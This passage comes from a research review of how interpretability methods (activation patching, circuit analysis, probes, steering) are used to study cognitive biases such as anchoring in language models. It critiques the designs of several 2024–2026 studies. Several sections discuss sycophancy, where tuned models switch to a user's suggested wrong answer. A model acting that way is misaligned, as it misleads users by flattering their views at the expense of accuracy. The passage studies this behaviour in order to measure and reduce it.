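A defender of carrying the method over could reply that most of these are faults of particular prompts. The repaired disease problem supports this, and so does a study of several biases in multiple-choice tests. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) added cues that point to a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B". Other prompts made it look as if the model had already chosen the wrong option, gave an irrelevant detail about that option, or included a worked example that answered the same question wrongly.

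Adding a cue makes the prompt longer, so its tokens no longer line up with those of the original prompt. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by patching attention heads only at the last token, where the model chooses its answer. In three of the five models they tested, giving eight heads the activations they had without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the answer changes that the cues had caused. Patching random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. In two models, they also selected heads without using one type of cue, and patching those heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the changes caused by that cue.

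This is good evidence that patching can work for biases unrelated to gender. But these tests meet most of the conditions for a usable swap, because they have a known right answer and two competing letters. Gupta and colleagues also counted only questions that a model answered correctly without the cue and incorrectly with it, so there was always a reaction to trace. The heads played only a modest role when models answered in free text. The study therefore doesn't show whether the method would work for base-rate neglect.

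Whether a search for a circuit succeeds can also depend on the format of the control prompts. *CircuitSteer* (2026) replaced the usual contrast prompts with unrelated text from Wikipedia and the web. The search then failed completely for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, because the new text lacked the multiple-choice format. Unrelated text still led to a working intervention for toxic language, although the circuit contained mostly different edges.

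When an experimenter adds a cue, the control may need added text too. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested eight models on decision problems for nine cognitive biases. Each problem was presented alone, after a neutral message from a user, and after a message in which the user showed a bias. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average size of the model's bias was 0.350 with the problem alone, 0.436 after the neutral message and 0.401 after the biased one. Adding a neutral message increased the model's bias by 0.086, and the model's bias was 0.035 lower when the message showed a bias. Without the neutral message for comparison, the user's bias would seem to have increased the model's bias by 0.051.

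The neutral message made a significant difference in all eight models and increased the measured bias in seven. But these averages ignore the direction of the bias, so a model that merely became more erratic would also score higher.

Software can do some of this work. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a toolkit that generates counterfactual prompts when none are available. It can check whether the two prompts have suitable lengths, whether their labels are consistent and how far the meaning has shifted. These checks can catch a badly matched pair, but they cannot make a model use a base rate that has no effect on its answers.

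### Gender swaps have some of the same faults

Gender swaps are less clean than the list of conditions suggests. Even swapping "nurse" for "man" changes more than gender, and the problem is worse in longer texts. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the answer changed in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing a single sentence instead changed the answer in 14.1% of cases, a statistically indistinguishable rate. Without the paraphrases for comparison, they could easily have concluded that the model was particularly sensitive to gender.

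Yang and colleagues call every such edit a "compound treatment" because it changes the wording along with the intended variable. They recommend comparing its effect with that of a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the tokens. They re-examined a study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style on treatment decisions. With these baselines, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The same approach did detect gender bias when models inferred people's occupations from their biographies, so it does not hide every effect.

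This weakens the contrast between social and cognitive biases. "The nurse said that" is easy to work with partly because it is four words long and leads to a pronoun. A medical case about a woman is in some ways harder to control than a multiple-choice anchoring question, so the length and realism of a prompt may matter as much as the type of bias. Failures to react are a more fundamental obstacle, which better wording alone does not remove.

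### Whether a pair of prompts is too crude

In *CBMAS*, Ismail, Kuang and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to paired prompts, arguing that comparing "He is a doctor" with "She is a doctor" treats bias as all-or-nothing and misses how it varies in between. They instead steer GPT-2 Small, increasing the strength of the steering vector in small steps and plotting the model's preference at each step. They apply this to behaviours such as sycophancy and reassurance. A reassurance vector added at the start of the network strongly affected the preference read from layer 1, but the effect had mostly faded by layer 11.

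The objection is only partly fair. Vig and colleagues compare two prompts, but they measure the preference as a ratio that can take any positive value. An experimenter can also use a series of cues, as Gupta and colleagues did when they phrased a suggested answer at several strengths. Such a series shows how the output changes with the prompt. Steering shows how the output changes with the activations, which may be set to values that no real prompt would produce.

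The *CBMAS* method also depends on paired prompts. Its vector is the average difference between the activations after "I choose (A)" and after "I choose (B)", and in the published format the reassuring answer is always option A. The vector may therefore represent the letter A as well as reassurance, in which case the test measures whether the model prefers A to B. Ismail and colleagues used random vectors as a control, which would not reveal this problem, but reversing the options in half of the examples would. They acknowledge that their method does not identify which components cause a bias.

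### Searching for the right edit automatically

Experimenters do not have to think of every swap themselves. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, present CHIVE, a system developed at Anthropic that searches for prompt edits which change a model's behaviour. It works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each of many prompts 30 times.
2. A second model reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
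3. An AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, collects new answers each time and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A judge model checks how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code that produces random numbers. The code named its two inputs "max" and "min", although "max" did not set the maximum of the result, and Gemma stated the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30. This resembles a framing effect, and the renaming would make a good swap. A full investigation costs about one to two dollars.

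CHIVE's results do not show how often such a clean edit exists. For their evaluation, Karvonen and colleagues removed cases with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, or results they could not reproduce. For Gemma, they kept 1,294 of 4,433 tested claims about edits, but they dropped some of the others to balance the numbers of true and false claims. In a blog post about the project, they write that designing a clean counterfactual to isolate a suspected cause "is often difficult", though they are discussing explanations of model behaviour in general, not cognitive biases.

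The search also favours biases in which the model reacts to something in the prompt. If a model neglected base rates, changing the base rate would have little effect, and CHIVE would record that the edit made no difference. CHIVE might still find the bias indirectly, for example if the agent removed the description of the person and the answer improved.

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test interpretability tools. They gave an AI agent a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. Some agents could also use a tool that reads the model's activations, either by answering questions about them, describing them in ordinary language, or using a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved the predictions. For Gemma, they changed a standard accuracy score, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination,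 by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all settings. None of these changes differed reliably from zero.

The tools usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but rarely the causal link between them. An automated check of the plain-language descriptions found an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. This fits the earlier evidence that reading information from a model's activations does not show whether the model uses it.

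The result does not apply to activation patching or steering. Karvonen and colleagues excluded both because changing the activations would come close to running the experiment whose outcome the agent had to predict.

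## What internal studies of cognitive biases have found

The anchoring study by Owusu and colleagues is the most complete attempt to find a circuit for a cognitive bias, and it avoids most of the difficulties with swaps. Other researchers have studied a wider range of biases using probes and steering, which don't need matched prompts.

### A circuit for anchoring

Owusu and colleagues turned 100 estimation questions from psychologists' anchoring experiments into multiple-choice questions. One question, for example, has a correct answer of 27 days, a low anchor of 15 and a high anchor of 49. In each anchored prompt, the question follows a mention of a slot machine that stopped on one of the anchors. In the control prompt, X's replace the anchor. The nine options include the correct answer, both anchors and values in between. To limit the influence of option order, they presented each question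 with its options in four different orders, which gave 400 pairs of prompts for each type of anchor.

For the high anchor in the example, they measure

m = logit of the letter for 27 − logit of the letter for 49

The effect of the anchor is m on the anchored prompt minus m on the control prompt, so a negative effect means the anchor became more likely relative to the correct answer. The researchers also calculated the model's average answer, weighting each option by its probability, and expressed the shift as a share of the range of options. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each as a base model and after instruction tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to follow requests.

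| Model | Change in m, low anchor | Change in m, high anchor | Shift in average answer, low anchor | Shift in average answer, high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | −1.28 | −2.29 | −0.112 | +0.134 |
| Qwen, tuned | −3.69 | −7.10 | −0.141 | +0.202 |
| Llama, base | −0.12 | −0.31 | −0.035 | +0.042 |
| Llama, tuned | −0.78 | −1.41 | −0.063 | +0.023 |

All four models moved towards the anchor on average, but by very different amounts. The options in the example span 34 days, so a shift of 0.202 would be about 7 days and a shift of 0.042 about 1.5 days. A change of −7.10 in m multiplies the odds of 49 against 27 by about 1,200, while a change of −0.31 multiplies them by only 1.4.

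The two measures agree only partly. For high anchors, their rank correlation across questions was 0.75 in base Llama but 0.18 in tuned Llama. A circuit that explains m in tuned Llama may therefore miss much of the anchor's effect on the model's answers.

The researchers ranked edges with EAP-IG and measured recovery as the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, as in *MIB*. Recovery scores were 0.915 to 0.971 with EAP-IG, compared with 0.361 to 0.714 when they ranked whole components instead. They conclude that anchoring depends more on paths between components than on isolated "biased" components.

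The recovery score is a lenient test of small circuits, because 90% of the curve's horizontal axis covers circuits with more than a tenth of the edges. Random sets of edges mostly score about 0.25, even though they recover nothing at 5% of the edges. The results at 5% are more informative, although in Llama 5% is still about 80,000 edges.

| Model and anchor | Its own circuit | Circuit for the other anchor | Circuit from the other version of the model |
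|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base, low | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.291 |
| Qwen tuned, low | 0.890 | 1.743 | 1.863 |
| Llama base, low | 0.678 | 0.689 | 0.405 |
| Llama tuned, low | 0.408 | 0.807 | 0.166 |
| Qwen base, high | 0.998 | 0.991 | 1.103 |
| Qwen tuned, high | 1.066 | 0.461 | 0.875 |
| Llama base, high | 0.856 | 0.874 | 1.000 |
| Llama tuned, high | 0.864 | 0.641 | 0.571 |

Circuits transfer well between low and high anchors in the two base models. In tuned Qwen, the high-anchor circuit overshoots the low-anchor effect by 74%, while the low-anchor circuit recovers less than half of the high-anchor effect. The researchers cap each value at 1 before averaging the two directions, so this pair's average of 0.730 does not reflect the overshoot. In tuned Llama, the high-anchor circuit recovers twice as much of the low-anchor effect as the low-anchor circuit does. High anchors have larger effects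 on m in every model, so they may simply give a less noisy ranking of the edges.

Circuits transfer less well across instruction tuning in some cases. The low-anchor circuit from tuned Qwen recovers only 0.291 of the effect in base Qwen, while the base model's own circuit recovers 0.917. High-anchor circuits mostly transfer. The weak low-anchor transfer would have been hard to predict from circuit overlap, because the base and tuned versions share 64% to 66% of their top edges, almost as many as the low-anchor and high-anchor circuits share within one model (66% to 71%). As with the social-bias circuits, comparing circuits from two halves of the questions in one unchanged model would show how much of the difference between circuits is noise.

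The important edges are mostly in the middle and late layers in Qwen and in earlier layers in Llama, and their location is almost the same for low and high anchors. In Qwen, connections between attention heads and MLP blocks make up less than 5% of all edges but about 30% of the top-ranked ones.

### Pulling an estimate or matching a number

The anchor appears twice in these prompts, on the slot machine and among the options. Language models easily detect repetition, so part of the circuit may just find the option that repeats an earlier number and raise the score of its letter. This would lower m even if the anchor had no influence on the model's estimate of the quantity.

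The average answer could also shift because the model sometimes repeats the anchor. Suppose the anchor moves 20% of the probability from 27 to 49 and changes nothing else. The average answer then rises by 0.2 × 22, or 4.4 days, which is 0.13 of the range and about the same as the shift in base Qwen. The good transfer between low and high anchors also fits this explanation, since a circuit that matches numbers should work for 15 as well as for 49.

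A test with fewer answer options gives some evidence that tuned Qwen does not merely prefer repeated numbers. Both anchors shifted its answers in the expected direction on 66% of questions with nine options, 12% with three, and 2% with two. In the two-option version, a high anchor lowered the average answer by 0.421 of the range and a low anchor raised it by 0.105. A model that merely preferred repeated numbers should not have moved away from them. Base Llama showed the expected pattern on at least 76% of questions regardless of the number of options, so short lists do not always cause this reversal. But the reversal does limit the circuit findings to a particular answer format.

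A better control would leave the anchor out of the options. For example, the slot machine could still stop on 49, but the nearest options would be 46 and 52. Both should become more likely relative to the low options if the number pulls the estimate upwards, but neither should if the model only matches numbers. An experimenter could then test the original circuit on these prompts, using the nearest option in place of the anchor when calculating m. If the effect persisted but the circuit failed to recover it, the circuit probably matched numbers. If the effect disappeared, the apparent anchoring in the original task was probably number matching.

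*CBEVAL* (Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues, 2024) used a prompt that asks roughly how many jellybeans are in a jar, mentions that a friend guesses 750, and offers 50, 200, 800 and 1,200 as answers. The model tended to pick 800, so a number may shift the model's answer toward a nearby option even when the number isn't on the list. But a friend's guess can be real evidence, unlike a slot machine's number, and measuring its effect would also require knowing how often the model picks 800 without it.

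A smaller problem is that the X's, unlike 15 or 49, are not a number, so the circuit may include edges that respond to any number. Swapping 15 for 49 and measuring the difference between the logits of the two anchors would cancel out these edges.

### Earlier work on anchoring

In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) applied activation patching to tuned Llama-3.1-8B. They used ten questions that had shown anchoring in their output tests. In six, the model first judges whether the answer is higher or lower than the anchor and then gives an estimate. In the other four, an irrelevant number precedes the question.

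Huang and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of the anchor and other key words. Then they restored the original activation of one word in one layer at a time and measured how far the model's next-word distribution returned to normal. Restoring the anchor brought the distribution closer to normal only before the middle layers, and no more than restoring the subject of the question did. They conclude that anchoring is a shallow effect.

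The experiment doesn't establish this. As with patches at the position of "nurse", the information could leave the anchor's position early and still change the estimate in a late layer. The measure also counts changes in the output that are unrelated to the anchor's pull. The experiment used only ten questions and one model, so its result is at most a hint. The later edges Owusu and colleagues found in Qwen suggest the result does not hold for all models.

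Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, stayed outside the network and asked how much the anchor contributes to the output compared with other parts of the prompt. The study covers six models, from a small GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. It divides each prompt into an opening scene, a comparison question, an estimation question and the anchor. For each candidate answer from 0% to 100%, it calculates

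contribution of the anchor = average of [log p(answer) with the anchor − log p(answer) without it]

The average covers all eight ways of including or leaving out the other three parts. This average is a Banzhaf value, which was originally used to measure the power of voters in a coalition.

Higher anchors usually raised the models' average estimates. With anchors of 10 and 65, the estimates typically differed by about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 in the original human experiment, which used a different question. But the anchor's contribution often did not change in line with the estimates. In GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million parameters, the higher anchor often raised the estimate while the anchor's average contribution fell.

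The study averages the contribution over all 101 answers, which helps explain this disagreement. If an anchor of 65 made every high answer more likely and every low answer less likely by the same factor, its average contribution would be about zero despite a large shift in the estimate. The average shows whether the anchor makes percentage answers more likely in general, not whether it pulls them upwards. Valencia-Clavijo also says that the method does not identify internal mechanisms.

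### Reading and steering bias in *CogBias*

Researchers can use probes and steering to study biases that have no good swap. The *CogBias* study, by a different team of Huang and colleagues, applies both methods to Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. It groups biases into four families: judgement (which includes anchoring), information processing, social bias, and response habits such as choosing the first option.

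In their first experiment, Huang and colleagues trained probes to distinguish prompts that contained a bias trigger from prompts that also began with a warning to think carefully and use only objective facts. The probes were more than 99% accurate, but the researchers realised that they were probably detecting the warning, which appeared in only one of the two conditions. They call this instruction detection and name three signs of it: accuracy was nearly perfect even in the earliest layers, it was the same for 30 very different biases, and a probe trained on one model failed on the other.

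In the second experiment, the two prompts contain instructions of equal length. One encourages the model to trust a mental shortcut, for example with the claim that similar past cases "often provide reliable indicators of future performance". The other tells the model to distrust the shortcut. The probes were 97.8% accurate on average, which the researchers take as evidence that the models represent the biases themselves.

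The new design rules out prompt length and the presence of an instruction as explanations for the probe's success, but the two instructions still differ in content. A probe can succeed by detecting whether the prompt contains "trust" or "distrust", even if the choice of instruction doesn't change the model's answer. The training labels don't record whether an answer was biased.

The warning signs that the researchers themselves identified also reappear. For judgement biases, accuracy averaged 99.82% across the 80 layers of each model, so no single layer can be below about 85%, and even the first layer must distinguish the two instructions well. Probes again failed to transfer between models, at 49.7% accuracy, but this time the researchers interpret the failure as evidence of model-specific representations. The failure is weak evidence for either interpretation, because there is no reason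 to expect two separately trained models to use the same coordinates for the same concept.

One way to avoid the confound would be to train the probe on the two instructions and test it on prompts with neither. If the probe predicted which anchored questions the model would get wrong, it would be detecting something related to the bias.

To steer the model, Huang and colleagues averaged the difference in activations between the "trust" and "distrust" prompts, then subtracted a multiple of that average from the model's activations while it answered. At the best settings, this reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. They then repeated the test at a fixed strength with 100 random directions. The table shows the change in the share of biased answers; more negative values are better.

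| Bias family | Llama, learned direction | Llama, random | Qwen, learned direction | Qwen, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | −0.121 | −0.111 | −0.120 | −0.123 |
| Information processing | −0.116 | −0.087 | −0.117 | −0.100 |
| Social | −0.118 | −0.100 | −0.119 | −0.114 |
| Response | −0.130 | −0.145 | −0.120 | −0.122 |

None of the eight differences between the learned and random directions is statistically significant, and the random directions did slightly better in three cases. A direction learned for one family also worked almost as well on the others. The researchers acknowledge that any large enough disturbance seems to reduce the bias score. They still maintain that the learned directions capture something meaningful because they did better on average, but the comparison with random directions gives little support for that claim.

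The disturbance can be severe. In preliminary tests, a strength of 0.5 cut accuracy on ten easy questions, such as the capital of France, from 100% to 6.7%. Strengths of 3 to 8 removed all measured bias, but a model too damaged to answer simple questions may also be unable to give a recognisably biased answer.

The abstract reports the reduction of 26% to 32% alongside negligible damage to Llama on 25 benchmarks, but these results come from different settings. The reduction required strengths of 1.6 to 3.0 in Llama, while the benchmarks used a strength of 0.1, at which bias fell by only 5 to 9 percentage points. Qwen did better on social and response biases, which fell by 14 to 15 points while its benchmark performance dropped by about 1 point or less. A similar reduction in judgement biases lowered its benchmark performance by 19 points.

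### Comparing answers that flipped with answers that held

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the instruction confound by labelling prompts according to what the model did. It covers seven biases in multiple-choice questions, using models from five families with seven to nine billion parameters. The cues, such as a user's suggested answer or a fake earlier reply from the model, resemble those in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, by some of the same researchers.

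They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the cue. Some of these answers flipped to the cued option when the cue was present, while others held. The researchers calculated

direction = average activation when the answer flipped − average activation when it held

Both averages come from prompts with the same type of cue, so the presence of the cue cannot explain the difference. The prompts without the cue serve only to check that the model could answer correctly. They don't need to have the same number of tokens as the prompts with the cue, because no activations are copied between them.

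The researchers tested whether a direction generalises by learning it from three sets of questions and applying it to a fourth. The decoding score in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen case where the answer flipped lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen case where it held, so 0.5 is chance. They then subtracted the direction at the last token in every layer. For each model, they chose the subtraction strength that corrected the largest number of flipped answers while preserving at least 90% of those that had held.

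| Model | Decoding score | Flipped answers corrected | Held answers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.74 | 7.4% | 96.4% |
| Qwen | 0.82 | 20.1% | 94.8% |
| Gemma | 0.78 | 14.6% | 97.7% |
| Mistral | 0.69 | 13.2% | 90.4% |
| OLMo | 0.76 | 15.7% | 92.8% |

Random directions of the same strength corrected less than 5%, so unlike in *CogBias*, the learned direction clearly matters. Steering is still only a modest repair. Qwen had 3,677 answers that flipped and 11,906 that did not. If the percentages applied evenly, steering would correct about 740 of Qwen's answers and spoil about 620. For Gemma, it would correct about 760 and spoil about 260.

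The direction might have represented a particular answer letter, since some letters were more common among the flipped answers. When Gupta and colleagues balanced the letters, the decoding scores did not change significantly. The anchoring circuit needs a similar check for repeated numbers.

The direction may partly measure uncertainty, and this possibility is harder to rule out. A model is probably easier to mislead when it has low confidence in its answer, so cases where the answer flipped and cases where it held may differ in confidence even before the cue appears. To control for the content of the questions, the researchers trained probes on prompts without the cue, but they used activations from the base models. Running the same control on the tuned models would show how much of the decoding score comes from the tuned model's uncertainty.

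Most base models rarely followed the cues. Base Llama flipped its answer on 11 pairs of prompts, while tuned Llama did so on about 5,950. OLMo's developers released several intermediate versions, which show that the share of known answers that flipped rose from 5.3% to 57.7% after the first stage of tuning, in which the model learns from example responses. Base Qwen was an exception and flipped more often than tuned Qwen.

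Anchoring, by contrast, seems to appear before tuning. In the experiments of Owusu and colleagues, base Llama shifted in the expected direction after both anchors on 85% of questions, although the shifts were small. The two studies measure different things, since a probability can shift without changing the chosen answer. Even so, the claim that tuning largely creates these biases should be tested before it is extended from suggested answers to irrelevant numbers.

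Different biases only partly share directions. A user's suggestion and a fake earlier reply both push the model towards a stated answer, but their directions point slightly away from each other in Llama and only partly agree in the other model families. At a stronger setting in Llama, using a bias's own direction corrected 29.2% of flipped answers, compared with 21.9% for a direction from another bias and 0.8% for a random direction.

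In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, by contrast, a few attention heads mediated several of these biases. The two findings are compatible because one head can write in different directions depending on the prompt. In three models, patching those heads also reversed far more of the changed answers than steering did. But a patch at the last token inserts activations from a run in which the model was about to answer the same question correctly. Those activations may carry the correct answer, whereas a steering direction averaged over many questions cannot.

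All these results come from single-letter answers. In a pilot with step-by-step reasoning, Gupta and colleagues found a much weaker direction that had little in common with the original one.

### What directions and circuits can each establish

A direction can show that a model's activations distinguish two kinds of case across many prompts. If steering along it works better than steering along random directions, the direction also partly controls the answer. The direction found by Gupta and colleagues can flag likely errors on questions from a new dataset without control prompts. The anchoring circuit doesn't provide a score for individual prompts that could be used this way.

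But finding a direction does not explain how the activations came to differ. A late layer may contain a clear direction for "about to follow the cue" because earlier layers have already determined the answer. Steering along that direction would change the answer even if the direction played no part in detecting the cue or weighting it.

Circuit analysis addresses that question by tracing the effect of a changed input through particular connections. Owusu and colleagues can test whether a given set of connections is enough to restore the difference between the slot machine's number and the X's. Their result does not show what those connections represent, so number matching remains a possible explanation. The result also depends on a swap that changes the output.

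Methods based on directions relax this last requirement. In principle, researchers could study base-rate neglect by comparing cases in which a model uses the base rate with cases in which it doesn't, even without a one-word swap that produces the bias. They would still need enough cases of both kinds. OLMo followed the fake earlier reply about 99% of the time, so Gupta and colleagues had too few cases in which it resisted to test that direction. A model that always neglected base rates would present the same problem.

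The two approaches could also check each other. For anchoring, researchers could learn a direction by comparing questions where the anchor changed the model's answer with questions where it did not, and measure how much each edge in the circuit contributes to that direction. If the edges that restore m also move activations along this direction when the anchor is missing from the options, number matching would be a much less likely explanation.
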